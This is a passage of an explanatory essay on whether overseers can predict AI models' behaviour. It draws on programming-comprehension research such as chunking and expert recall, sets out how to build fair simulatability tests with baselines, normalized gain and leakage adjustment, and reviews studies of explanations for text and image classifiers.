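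Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the unusual layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, except among those who also saw a message pointing out the unusual layout. These results support the distraction explanation, though all four experiments used members of the public and the same kind of price model.

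The researchers themselves could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that it got wrong. An overseer might do better to study the weights for weaknesses like this one than to use them to work out the model's predictions case by case.

### What paper and software can relieve

People don't have to trace a program in their heads. Programmers can use paper, or a debugger, which runs a program one line at a time and displays its variables. Using tools to free up working memory is known as cognitive offloading, and *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming Tasks* (2026) gives calculators as an example. Crichton and colleagues accept that many of their results would have been very different if participants could have used a pen.

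Writing values down on paper largely removes the limit of about seven, and it prevents most swaps if people label what they write. Displays can also help people keep their place. For example, the programming editor DrRacket draws lines from a variable to everywhere the program uses it, which should help on-demand tracers find their way back.

But participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues already had most of this help. Their worksheets for the regression and the neural network set out every step in order, with a box for each intermediate value, and suggested using a search engine for the hardest calculation. They still got only 64% right on the regression and 60% on the neural network. When the input was changed, they could see everything they had written down the first time, but this hardly helped on the neural network.

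Working on paper doesn't reduce the number of steps a person has to trace. Someone who gets 99% of steps right will get through 16 steps without a mistake about 85% of the time, but through 100 steps only about 37% of the time, though not every mistake changes a yes-or-no answer. Tracing a single run of a model that needs a billion multiplications would also take almost 32 years at one multiplication per second.

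A debugger solves both problems because the computer carries out the steps, but the person is then watching the program produce the output instead of predicting it. An overseer who steps through the eight-term loan model will see the score reach 52 and the model approve the loan. They still have to work out that one more missed payment would lower the score to 27 and the model would reject the loan.

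## What do experts see that novices miss?

Experienced programmers recognise much of the code they read as familiar chunks, so they don't have to trace most of it. The best-known evidence for chunks comes from chess.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. Strong players remembered many more pieces than beginners when the position came from a real game. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, most of that advantage disappeared. Apparently, strong players had learned arrangements that recur in real games and could remember several pieces as one item, rather than having better memories in general.

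### Intact and scrambled programs

McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, ran a similar test with a 31-line program in ALGOL W. They recruited 24 beginners who were starting a course in the language, 23 intermediates who had just finished one, and six experts who taught it. About half of each group saw the normal program, and the rest saw its lines in random order. Everyone studied the program for two minutes, then had three minutes to write down what they remembered, and did this five times.

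Experts remembered the most from the normal program and beginners remembered the least, and the gap grew over the five rounds. Experts and beginners didn't differ significantly in how much they remembered from the scrambled program.

The experts' advantage must have depended mostly on how the lines fitted together, since both versions of the program contained exactly the same lines. Better memory, more effort, or daily familiarity with the language's words should have helped experts with both versions. Only three experts saw each version, so the lack of a significant difference on the scrambled program is weak evidence by itself. But the effect of skill also differed significantly between the two versions, which is stronger evidence.

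The lines people remembered also fit this account. By the last round, all three experts and 10 of the 12 intermediates remembered the line that opened a loop for reading in a table of numbers, but none of the 12 beginners did. Two experts, one intermediate and no beginners remembered the middle line of a later passage that swapped two values.

In a second experiment, 22 people memorised 21 words that have a special meaning in ALGOL W and recited them 25 times. The researchers treated words as a chunk if a person always recited them together. Seven of the eight experts grouped IF, THEN and ELSE, which together express a choice between two actions, but only one of the eight beginners did. Another beginner seems to have memorised the list as a story, with phrases such as "TRUE IS REAL THEN FALSE". On average, the beginners grouped the words about as much as the experts did and nested the groups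 about as deeply, but they put different words together. McKeithen and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the experts' groupings made them skilled.

In *What's in a chunk?*, de Groot repeated the recall test online with a Java program. The effects of expertise and scrambling were only marginally significant, but participants had one round instead of five, and in the original experiment the gap had widened with repetition.

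### Plans and conventions

Experts can also use familiar patterns to predict code they haven't seen. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that expert programmers know both programming plans, such as the running total, and rules of discourse, which are the conventions programmers follow when they combine plans into a program. One such convention is that a variable's name should reflect what the variable does.

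In *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983) tested this by asking programmers to fill in a missing line. The two programs below are Python versions of their Pascal originals. Both average the numbers a user enters. The user enters 99999 to finish, and that number shouldn't count towards the average. "!=" means "is not equal to".

This program follows the usual plans:

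```
1  total = 0
2  ____________
3  num = 0
4  while num != 99999:
5      num = read_number()
6      if num != 99999:
7          total = total + num
8          count = count + 1
9  print(total / count)
```

This one doesn't:

```
1  total = -99999
2  ____________
3  num = 0
4  while num != 99999:
5      num = read_number()
6      total = total + num
7      count = count + 1
8  print(total / count)
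```

The missing line in the first program is "count = 0". The second program adds the final 99999 to the total and counts it as one of the numbers, so it has to start the total at -99999 and the count at -1 to cancel this out. If the user enters 10, 20 and 99999, both programs print 15. The second would print 10 if its missing line were the usual "count = 0".

Of the 47 programmers who saw the conventional program, 37 filled the gap correctly, compared with three of the 44 who saw the unconventional one. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the results table and the rest of the argument match the figures given here.) Those three took about four minutes on average, while the people who got the conventional program right took just over two. The unconventional program is shorter, and the two standard measures of complexity that Soloway and colleagues considered would both have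 rated it easier.

These participants had nearly finished at least two semesters of programming, so they were experienced students more than experts. In 1984, Soloway and Ehrlich compared novices with more advanced programmers and found that the advanced group lost most of its advantage on programs that broke the conventions. Chase and Simon had found much the same with random chess positions, but those make no sense to anyone, whereas these programs worked. An expert's predictions can fail on a correct, orderly system just because its author did something in an unusual way.

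Later research complicates this account. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of program comprehension summarizes several of the studies. Vessey found that programmers' knowledge varied a lot from person to person and didn't seem to consist of standard scripts. Davies compared programmers with similar amounts of programming experience and found that those with program design experience used plans more. So programmers may not learn plans through years of coding alone.

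### When knowing the purpose hurts

Chunks leave out detail, and some questions are about that detail. In 1984, Beth Adelson gave expert and novice programmers a flowchart of a program, then the program itself, then a question about it. Each flowchart showed either what the program produced or the steps it took, and each question asked about one or the other. For a program that draws a rectangular field with a border, a question about the result might be whether the field is wider than it is long, and a question about the steps might be which side of the border the program draws first.

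*From deep to superficial categorization with increasing expertise* (Ormerod, Fritz and Ridgway, 1999) summarizes Adelson's results. Experts made fewer errors than novices when the flowchart and the question were of the same kind, but novices did better than experts when a flowchart of what the program produced came before a question about its steps. Adelson's explanation was that experts naturally remember what code does, while novices remember how it does it.

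Ormerod and colleagues object that the experiment set experts up to fail by giving them a task typical of novices, and that it may show only that "experts make poor novices". They note that nobody had yet demonstrated the effect in realistic work.

There is also evidence that experts usually remember the steps better than novices do. In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) gave 20 professional programmers and 20 students 15 minutes to study a 135-line program, then took it away and asked questions about it. The table shows some of each group's average scores.

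| Task | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the goals of the whole program | 6.15 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |
| Describe how two procedures achieve their goals | 2.9 of 4 | 0.85 of 4 |
| Label simple fragments, such as adding one to a counter | 4 of 4 | 3.7 of 4 |
| Label complex fragments, such as a sorting routine | 3.7 of 4 | 1.7 of 4 |

The differences on the first and third tasks weren't statistically significant, but those on the other two were large and significant. Novices could say what the program was for almost as well as experts, but were much worse at explaining how it worked. This makes it unlikely that experts generally remember what a program is for and forget how it works. Adelson's result is better read as a warning about what happens when someone tells an expert the purpose first.

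Many explanations of AI systems describe what the system does but not the steps it takes, so overseers often have to fill in the steps themselves. Suppose a loan model is explained as "refuses applicants who can't afford the repayments". An experienced loan officer will probably assume that the model judges affordability in the usual way. If it doesn't, the officer may predict its decisions worse than a newcomer who works through the actual rule. Susan Wiedenbeck found something similar with beacons, the familiar features in code that suggest what a program does. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did, and false beacons tended to mislead programmers about the program's purpose.

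### Experts in a large program

Most of these experiments used programs that fit on a few pages. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues (2007) watched 13 developers work on jEdit, a text editor with 54,720 lines of Java. In each of two tasks, the developers had an hour and a half to find out why part of the design was bad and improve it.

One task involved a function called "getFoldLevel". Its name suggests that it only looks up how deeply a line of text is nested in collapsible sections, but it also recalculates out-of-date values and stores them for later, in what programmers call a cache. One minute into the task, an expert said, "Well this is just updating a cache." A novice who had spent ten minutes reading the function still hadn't seen how it changed anything. Another spent more than 12 minutes on it and could describe each statement correctly, but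 never described the function as a cache.

The experts read no more of the code than the novices did, and they skipped parts that turned out not to matter, such as a setting called "showCaretStatus". Two novices each spent seven minutes studying how the program set it before they found that it only controlled whether the status bar showed the cursor's position. LaToza and colleagues suggest that the experts had guessed this from the name. If so, they were predicting what code did without reading it, which is close to what an overseer needs to do with an AI system.

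Experts' changes also tended to address the cause of a problem, while novices' changes addressed symptoms. On the second task, all three experts added a switch that stopped unnecessary updates, which none of the ten novices proposed. But on the "getFoldLevel" task, one expert made the same superficial change as six of the novices, after rejecting a better idea because of a false assumption he never checked.

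This study is more useful for suggesting how experts work than for measuring how much better they are than novices. Only three participants counted as experts. Two had at least ten years of industry experience. The third had three years, as did two of the novices. The researchers classed him as an expert partly because he made the same changes as the other experts on one task, so the comparison of changes is partly circular. They also chose what to compare after watching the sessions, and they say controlled experiments would be needed to test the differences.

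### A chunk has to be learned first

The word "cache" helped the expert because he already knew what caches do and why programmers use them. A novice hearing it for the first time would have had to learn a definition as well as understand the function.

The designers of interpretable AI models face the same problem. Suppose a bank shortens the main rule in its loan model by defining two terms, so that the model rejects anyone who is both "stretched" and "unsettled". "Stretched" means debts of more than a quarter of income or more than two missed payments. "Unsettled" means less than two years in the current job and less than three at the current address. The main rule now has two conditions instead of four, but a first-time reader has to look up both definitions, check four facts about the applicant, and remember the result for one term while working out the other.

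Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested how people cope with rule-based models of this kind and found that newly defined intermediate concepts slowed readers down. Participants were meeting the concepts for the first time, so this doesn't contradict the research on chunking. A loan officer who had used "stretched" for a year would probably recognise a stretched applicant at a glance. Designers can't create a chunk in a reader's head by naming a group of conditions, but they can use terms the reader already knows or allow time for practice.

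### Can overseers learn chunks for a trained model?

Overseers might be able to learn chunks, because people have done so in many fields, from chess to electronics, and can do it fairly quickly. The intermediates in McKeithen's experiment had taken only one more course than the beginners, yet most of the intermediates remembered the opening of the loop and none of the beginners did. The experts averaged just over 400 hours of experience in the language, about ten weeks of full-time work. An overseer could get that much practice with one AI model.

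Overseers could also get feedback easily, because they can predict the model's output, run the model, and see at once whether they were right. Someone who did this with thousands of loan applications might learn to recognise kinds of applicant that the model treats oddly, such as high earners who have just moved house. These would be chunks of the model's behaviour, and an overseer could learn them without understanding its weights.

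One reason to doubt that this expertise carries over to AI systems is that trained models don't share programmers' conventions. A programmer who sees "total = 0" can predict "count = 0" because other programmers have learned the same habits. Experts also reason about the people who wrote the code. One expert in LaToza's study judged whether a strange choice in jEdit was deliberate by asking whether the original developers were likely to make such a mistake. This kind of reasoning is little help with a trained model, because training rewards weights that produce good outputs, whether or not a person would find the method familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method of addition is a bit like the averaging program that starts its count at -1. Haiku's method usually works, but someone who knows the normal way to add would predict the wrong steps.

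Trained models, unlike scrambled programs, have internal patterns. But overseers would have to learn those patterns from scratch, with much less help than a programming student, whose teacher already knows the plans and can name them.

Developers also often replace a model within months, so an overseer who needs ten weeks to learn one may have little time left to use that knowledge. The problem is smaller if more of this knowledge carries over to the next model. Studies of programmers give mixed evidence on whether knowledge carries over between programming languages. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, Gilmore and Green concluded that programming plans are specific to a language, while Robertson and Yu found that programmers also use ways of organising code that don't depend on the language. Even if overseers' chunks carry over, they could be dangerous when the new model differs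 in a few important cases, because an experienced overseer would recognise the familiar pattern and might not check.

There is little direct evidence on whether machine-learning experts are better than other people at predicting what a model will do. Researchers who tested whether expertise affects how well people read AI systems' reasoning found no effect. But general knowledge of machine learning is different from long practice with a particular model. A fairer test of chunking would have overseers practice predicting one model's behavior for several weeks, with feedback, and then compare them with newcomers on typical and unusual inputs. If practice had taught them chunks, they should do much better than the newcomers on typical inputs but lose much of that lead on inputs that break the model's usual patterns.

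## How is a fair prediction test built?

Suppose an overseer reads the loan model's explanations and then correctly predicts 152 of 200 decisions, or 76%. That score alone doesn't show that the explanations helped. The overseer might have done as well without them by knowing how banks usually lend, or might have improved through practice during the test. Some explanations might also have given the answers away. A fair test has to rule out these possibilities.

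### A baseline without explanations

The most basic safeguard is to measure how well people predict without the explanations. Suppose people in a counterfactual test see an application, the model's decision on it, and a changed version of the application, and then predict the model's decision on the changed version. They predict 140 of 200 decisions correctly without explanations and 152 with them. The simulatability gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without, here 76% - 70% = 6 percentage points.

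Mayne and colleagues show the predictor the original input and the model's answer both with the explanation and in the baseline without it, so that only the explanation differs. If they had hidden the answer in the baseline, some of the apparent gain from the explanation would have come from seeing the answer, which people can see without any explanation.

The size of the gain also depends on how much room there was to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore define normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

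NSG = (accuracy with explanations - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)

In the example, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. People made 60 mistakes without explanations and 12 fewer with them. An NSG of 1 means people predicted perfectly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means the explanations misled people.

If people had got 180 right without explanations and 192 with them, the gain would still be 6 points, but the NSG would be 0.60. The measure becomes unreliable when the baseline is very high. At 190 right out of 200, ten mistakes are left, so one more correct answer raises the NSG by 0.10.

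Even a perfect explanation may not allow an NSG of 1, because many language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor who always named each model's most likely answer. This score, the highest possible NSG, was about 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other.

### Predicting the model's answer, not the true one

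People who are asked to predict a model's answer may just answer the question themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* described the model to volunteers as a "robot" and told them to predict the robot's answer instead of giving their own. The instructions for AI predictors in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* included an example in which the model's explanation claims that an elephant weighs about one pound, so the right prediction is that the model will say an elephant can't defeat a tiger.

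Instructions aren't enough if the model is nearly always right, because its answer will nearly always match the true answer. The models that Hase and Bansal tested were right on 81% of movie reviews and 83% of income records. On a random sample, someone who knew the true answers could have scored about 80% without learning anything about the models.

Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of four kinds of item, covering the model's correct and incorrect answers in each of the two categories. Someone who always gives the true answer scores 50% on this set. The researchers also checked that participants understood the balancing, because people who expected the model to be right most of the time would have good reason to guess the true answer every time.

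A predictor can also take a shortcut on counterfactual tests by repeating the model's original answer. Hase and Bansal blocked this by choosing changed inputs so that the model kept its original answer on half of them. Mayne and colleagues instead chose changed inputs whose correct answers varied. This variation makes it harder to succeed by always giving the same answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the test contains many of the model's mistakes.

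The disadvantage of balancing is that the score no longer measures how often an overseer would be right at work. Suppose an overseer predicts the model correctly in 90% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. They would score 65% on a balanced test, but 85% at a bank whose model is right nine times out of ten. Reporting the 90% and the 40% separately is more informative, especially as an overseer's main job is to anticipate the model's mistakes.

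### Explanations that give the answer away

In a forward test, the person sees an input and must predict the model's output. If they also see the explanation of that output, the test may be trivial, because an explanation such as "Refused because income is too low" contains the answer. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal used also included the model's predicted output.

According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies tested participants on the same inputs they had studied. Hase and Bansal instead had participants study 16 explained examples and then predict the model's output on different inputs. But participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. A low score may therefore be due more to limited memory than to a fault in the explanations. Letting people take notes would probably reduce this problem.

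Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept each explanation with its own input and adjusted the score instead. They count an explanation as leaking if the predictor can name the output from the explanation alone. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation, that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, reveals that the model chose exhaustion.

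Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the plain average of the gains on the two groups of items:

LAS = (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items) / 2

Suppose a forward test has 200 items. On 120 of them the explanation leaks and raises accuracy by 10 points. On the other 80 it doesn't leak, and accuracy stays the same. People get 12 more items right out of 200, so the raw gain is 6 points, while the LAS is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. If 180 explanations had leaked, with the same gain in each group, the raw gain would have been 9 points, but the LAS would still be 5.

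This adjustment can make a large difference. For one way of generating explanations, Hase and colleagues found that an AI predictor given the explanations was right on 93.7% of items, but the LAS was -15.8. Non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor, which could not be seen from the accuracy alone.

But LAS doesn't fully remove the influence of leaking items. In the example, the entire score of 5 comes from explanations that gave the answer away. Explanations that raised accuracy by 5 points in both groups would get the same score, though they would be much more useful to an overseer. Researchers should therefore report both gains as well as their average.

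LAS can also depend on very few items. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, though they don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. At 97%, only six items in a test of 200 would have explanations that don't leak, and those six would determine half the score.

Deciding which explanations leak is difficult too. Hase and colleagues used an AI predictor for this, and three of them checked 600 items by hand. People could guess the output from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that the predictor had classed as non-leaking.

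Counterfactual tests mostly avoid leakage, because the explanation is about the original decision and the person has to predict a different one.

### Practice and extra time

Hase and Bansal's participants predicted the same items twice, first without explanations and then with them, so the second set couldn't be easier than the first. The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw every item a second time and, in the forward test, went through the learning examples again. No group repeated the test without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much people would have improved anyway. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has the same weakness, because its volunteers also always started without explanations.

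Researchers could solve this with a control group, by randomly assigning half the participants to repeat the test without explanations. If that group improves by 4 points and the group with explanations improves by 6, the explanations account for only about 2 of the 6 points.

Explanations also give people more to read, so they may spend longer on each item and think about it more carefully. Researchers can record how long people take, or give the control group a text of similar length. Practice matters less with AI predictors because they can start afresh on every item. However, extra text might help them even if it reveals nothing about the target model. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing some self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

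### Enough people and enough items

A gain of 6 percentage points on 200 items may be luck. Suppose that 30 predictions changed from wrong to right when people saw the explanations, and 18 changed from right to wrong. The net gain is 12 correct predictions, or 6 points, but the margin of error is nearly 7 points, so the true effect could be zero. If 12 predictions had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, the gain would be the same, but the margin of error would be only about 3 points.

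These calculations treat every prediction as independent, which is too optimistic. If four people make 50 predictions each and one misunderstands the task, a quarter of the data is affected. Some items may also be unusually easy or hard for everyone. Hase and Bansal allowed for both problems by repeatedly drawing random samples of their participants and items and checking how much the result varied.

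One study tested 32 undergraduates on ten combinations of explanation method and type of data, so some combinations had only three or four complete tests. The margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points either way. A study this size can detect a large effect but could easily miss a gain of 6 points, which might still be useful to an overseer. Halving the margin takes about four times as much data.

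### Allowing "I can't tell"

Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input. If people can skip inputs, a very narrow explanation may look excellent. For example, the rule "refuse anyone who earns under 10,000" could let people predict perfectly for the few applicants it covers, but it doesn't help with the rest.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* let people say that they couldn't guess. One of its two measures, precision, is the share of predictions that match the model's output, counting only the inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. If an explanation implies an answer to six of ten changed questions and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the precision is 5/6, or 83%.

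An explanation's generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions it covers. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of content words two questions share by the number of distinct content words in the pair. "Would you approve a nurse earning 30,000?" and "Would you approve a teacher earning 30,000?" share three content words out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. If the explanation covered only these two questions, its generality would be 0.4.

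Neither measure includes a baseline. A precision of 83% does not show that the explanation helped if people would have predicted 83% of the same answers correctly without it. Generality measures the variety of the covered questions but ignores their number, so an explanation that covers two very different questions out of ten can score well. The share of questions covered, which is 60% in the first example, provides the missing information about number.

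The researchers checked that precision can detect bad explanations. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the wrong answer, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This check is useful for any prediction test, because a test that can't detect deliberately wrong explanations is unlikely to detect subtler faults.

### How far to change the input

Counterfactual tests also depend on how much the researchers change the input. If they change it too little, people can succeed by repeating the original answer. Changing only one thing at a time can also miss how a model combines information, as the loan models show. Suppose the test starts from the refused applicant who earns 28,000 and has no default:

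| Change | Income-only model | Points model |
|---|---|---|
| Add a recent default | refuse | refuse |
| Raise income to 60,000 | approve | approve |
| Do both | approve | refuse |

The two mental models lead to the same prediction when only one feature changes, so someone with the wrong model could get both of those cases right. They would make a mistake only when both features changed.

If researchers change the input too much, the test starts to measure knowledge of the world. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model says that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, because the hummingbird weighs about two grams and the pea about one. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know that a dollar bill weighs about a gram, and that the model believes this too. Mayne and colleagues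 point out that someone could understand the model's reasoning perfectly and still mispredict its answer.

World knowledge is hard to remove completely. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* told people to follow the explanation wherever it applied and use their own knowledge for anything it left out. For instance, if a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should predict that it will answer yes when asked whether pigs can. But if the model doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, it will answer no, and the prediction will count as wrong even though the model followed its own explanation.

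Mayne and colleagues limit this problem by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. For example, they might compare a heart patient with another patient in the dataset who differs only in age and cholesterol level. This allows for some combined effects while keeping the new case close enough to the original for the explanation to be relevant. The limit of two is somewhat arbitrary, and a test that follows it would miss a rule that depends on changing three features together. Mayne and colleagues tried other limits and reached the same conclusions.

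Using real records also avoids nonsensical inputs. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method of editing inputs produced medically inconsistent patients. Hase and Bansal's edited movie reviews were often unnatural too, such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." They defend including them by arguing that the model will do something with such inputs, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behavior. Both approaches seem reasonable for different purposes. Realistic inputs test how well an overseer can predict everyday behavior, while strange ones matter if users might try to trick the model. Mixing the two in one score would be a mistake.

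The type of change made to a question strongly affects how hard the test is. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people without explanations predicted 82% of answers correctly when the researchers changed a word, such as "all" to "some". They predicted only 36% correctly when the new question reversed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Explanations could therefore add at most 18 percentage points on the easier questions but 64 on the harder ones, so two studies can report very different gains just because they changed their questions differently.

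### What tests of programmers measure

Researchers who study how programmers understand code have used a wider range of tasks. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts how many studies used each task up to March 2026. The table gives some of those counts and what each task probably measures.

| Task | Studies | What it mainly measures | Other ways to succeed or fail |
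|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | 30 | Ability to trace the program | Tracing correctly without knowing what the program is for |
| Explain the code freely | 25 | Grasp of its purpose | Writing well, or guessing from names |
| Recall the code | 7 | Whether the reader has formed chunks | Learning the text by heart |
| Extend the code | 4 | Knowledge of how the parts depend on each other | Being good or bad at writing code |
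| Fill in a gap | 3 | Knowledge of plans and conventions | Guessing the usual line without understanding this program |

Researchers can easily measure something other than what they intended. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tested whether people understood their own code better than code from a language model. Participants were asked to find errors that the experimenters had inserted. They remembered more of their own code, and the researchers concede that they may have measured recall instead of comprehension.

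*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments and found the same lack of clear definitions as Heinonen and colleagues did. In practice, comprehension means whatever the experiment measures, such as the number of correct answers about a function or the time taken to find a bug. Wyrich and colleagues warn that this makes results difficult to compare.

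This matters more because different measures often disagree. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) reports that most of the few studies comparing common measures found no correlation between them. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) found that measures correlated in some studies but not in others, and found no explanation for the difference.

To find the most reliable measures, Arvan and colleagues asked five professional software engineers to rank eight Java methods of about 20 lines by how hard they were to understand. The engineers revised their rankings over three rounds after reading each other's reasons. Then 44 students worked on the same methods, and the researchers compared 14 measures of the students' performance with the engineers' ranking.

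Questions about what the code outputs for a given input matched the ranking best, and the time students took to answer them was the best single measure. Students' ratings of difficulty and their written summaries matched the ranking only weakly. Questions about syntax, such as how many loops there are, had either almost no relationship with the ranking or a negative one.

These results support using prediction as the main test of understanding, but eight short methods are a small sample. Arvan and colleagues measured how hard each piece of code was rather than how well each person understood it, and they didn't test recall, gap filling or modification.

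A person's mental model also depends on what they expect to do with it. Wyrich describes research in which some programmers studied how data moved through a whole program, while others read only the parts that seemed relevant to the change they had to make. The first group made the change more successfully. Similarly, participants who know that a test will ask only about income may ignore everything an explanation says about defaults. A test for overseers should therefore resemble their work and include questions they can't prepare for by learning one feature.

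### A mixed set of tasks for AI explanations

Each task has its own weaknesses, so a good test of AI explanations would combine several. The table gives one possible set, using the loan model.

| Task | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a changed case | Will the model approve this applicant if they earn 60,000 and have a recent default? | The main measure of whether an explanation helps |
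| Predict new cases after studying explained ones | Which of these 20 new applicants will the model approve? | Whether people have learned something that carries over |
| Change the decision | What is the smallest rise in income that would get this applicant approved? | Whether people know where the model's limits are |
| Find a mistake | Describe an applicant whom the model will wrongly refuse. | Whether people can decide what to test |
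| Explain freely | How does the model treat defaults? | Whether people are right for the right reasons |

The third task is the original form of counterfactual simulation, in which people invent the change themselves. This is a little like modifying a program. It is much harder to get right by luck than a choice between "approve" and "refuse". The fourth task, finding a mistake, is similar to finding a bug. Researchers can score the first three tasks by running the model, but to score the fourth they also need to know what the right decision would have been.

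Recall and gap filling are less useful here. An overseer can remember an explanation word for word without being able to apply it, and gap filling rewards knowledge of conventions that a trained model may not follow. But a short recall question could help explain a poor score by showing whether people forgot the explanation or remembered it but couldn't apply it.

Every task needs a group without explanations. Researchers should report each task's results separately, because the experience with code suggests that they may differ. An explanation might help people predict changed cases but not find mistakes, and an average would hide the difference.

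Free-form reasons for predictions are hard to score, so they work better as a check on the predictions than as a separate measure. The volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* wrote a short reason for each guess. Some reasons applied a rule from the model's explanation, while others just assumed that the model would stick to its first answer. If the explanation were "income too low", a reason such as "banks dislike defaults" would show that a correct prediction didn't come from it.

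## Do explanations help people predict classifiers?

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as the loan model sorts applicants into "approve" and "refuse". Several research groups have tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. Explanations clearly helped in a few tests, but in many others people predicted about as well without them.

### Movie reviews and incomes

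Hase and Bansal ran one of the first tests with a proper baseline. One classifier judged whether a movie review was positive, and the other judged from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested LIME, Anchor and two other methods, Prototype and Decision Boundary. Prototype classifies an input by finding the most similar known example and shows that example as the explanation. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips. They also tested a Composite explanation that combined all four.

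Without explanations, people correctly predicted 63% of classifier outputs on reviews and 71% on income records. Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points, and the Prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by almost 10 points. The Composite explanation gave people the most information, but it added only 4 points on reviews and almost nothing on income records.

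Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. If no method worked, about one of them would look significant by chance. But the margins of error were wide, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

In one test item, a model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this mostly to the words "funny" and "moment". An edited version of the review kept both words, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. With LIME or Prototype explanations, people predicted the output correctly five times out of six, up from three of six without them.

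The model also judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Anchor's rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" would very probably get the same output. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed five words, three of which changed, but their weights were tiny and gave no reason to expect a different output. The output became negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

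### Editing the input

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argued that predicting a model's output is too hard a test for people who have seen only a few examples. They asked their 173 participants to change the output as well as predict it. The classifiers labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell the difference only about 60% of the time, while the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so participants had few useful intuitions about the task.

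For each review, participants guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the review, without changing the experience it described. They saw the new output after each edit. Most groups also saw explanations, shown as highlighted words, during the 20 training reviews, but nobody saw them during the 10 test reviews.

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, and every group averaged between 53% and 61% correct. This was true even when the classifier simply added up a weight for each word and those exact weights determined the highlighting.

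Explanations did help some people edit reviews to change a classifier's output. One classifier was BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained on the reviews. They built a simple word-weighting model to imitate BERT, then showed one group that model's highlights and the 20 words that counted most towards each label. In the test, this group flipped BERT's output on 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had never seen explanations. People who had trained with LIME's highlights, which explain one review at a time, flipped it on 8%, which wasn't significantly different from the result without explanations.

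Editing a review to lower a classifier's confidence probably takes less knowledge than predicting the classifier's output. Someone who has learned that the classifier associates "my family" with fake reviews can delete the phrase and expect confidence to fall. To predict the output, they would have to weigh that phrase against everything else in the review. So an overseer looking for ways to make a model fail might benefit from an explanation that doesn't improve their predictions.

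### Heatmaps

For image classifiers, an attribution is usually a saliency map, or heatmap, laid over the image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to test six ways of making heatmaps and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps.

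Each person saw only one kind of heatmap or none. As a further control, one group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model.

The first classifier was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves, but it relied on whether the background was snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers chose images so that it was wrong on half of them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

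| Task | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
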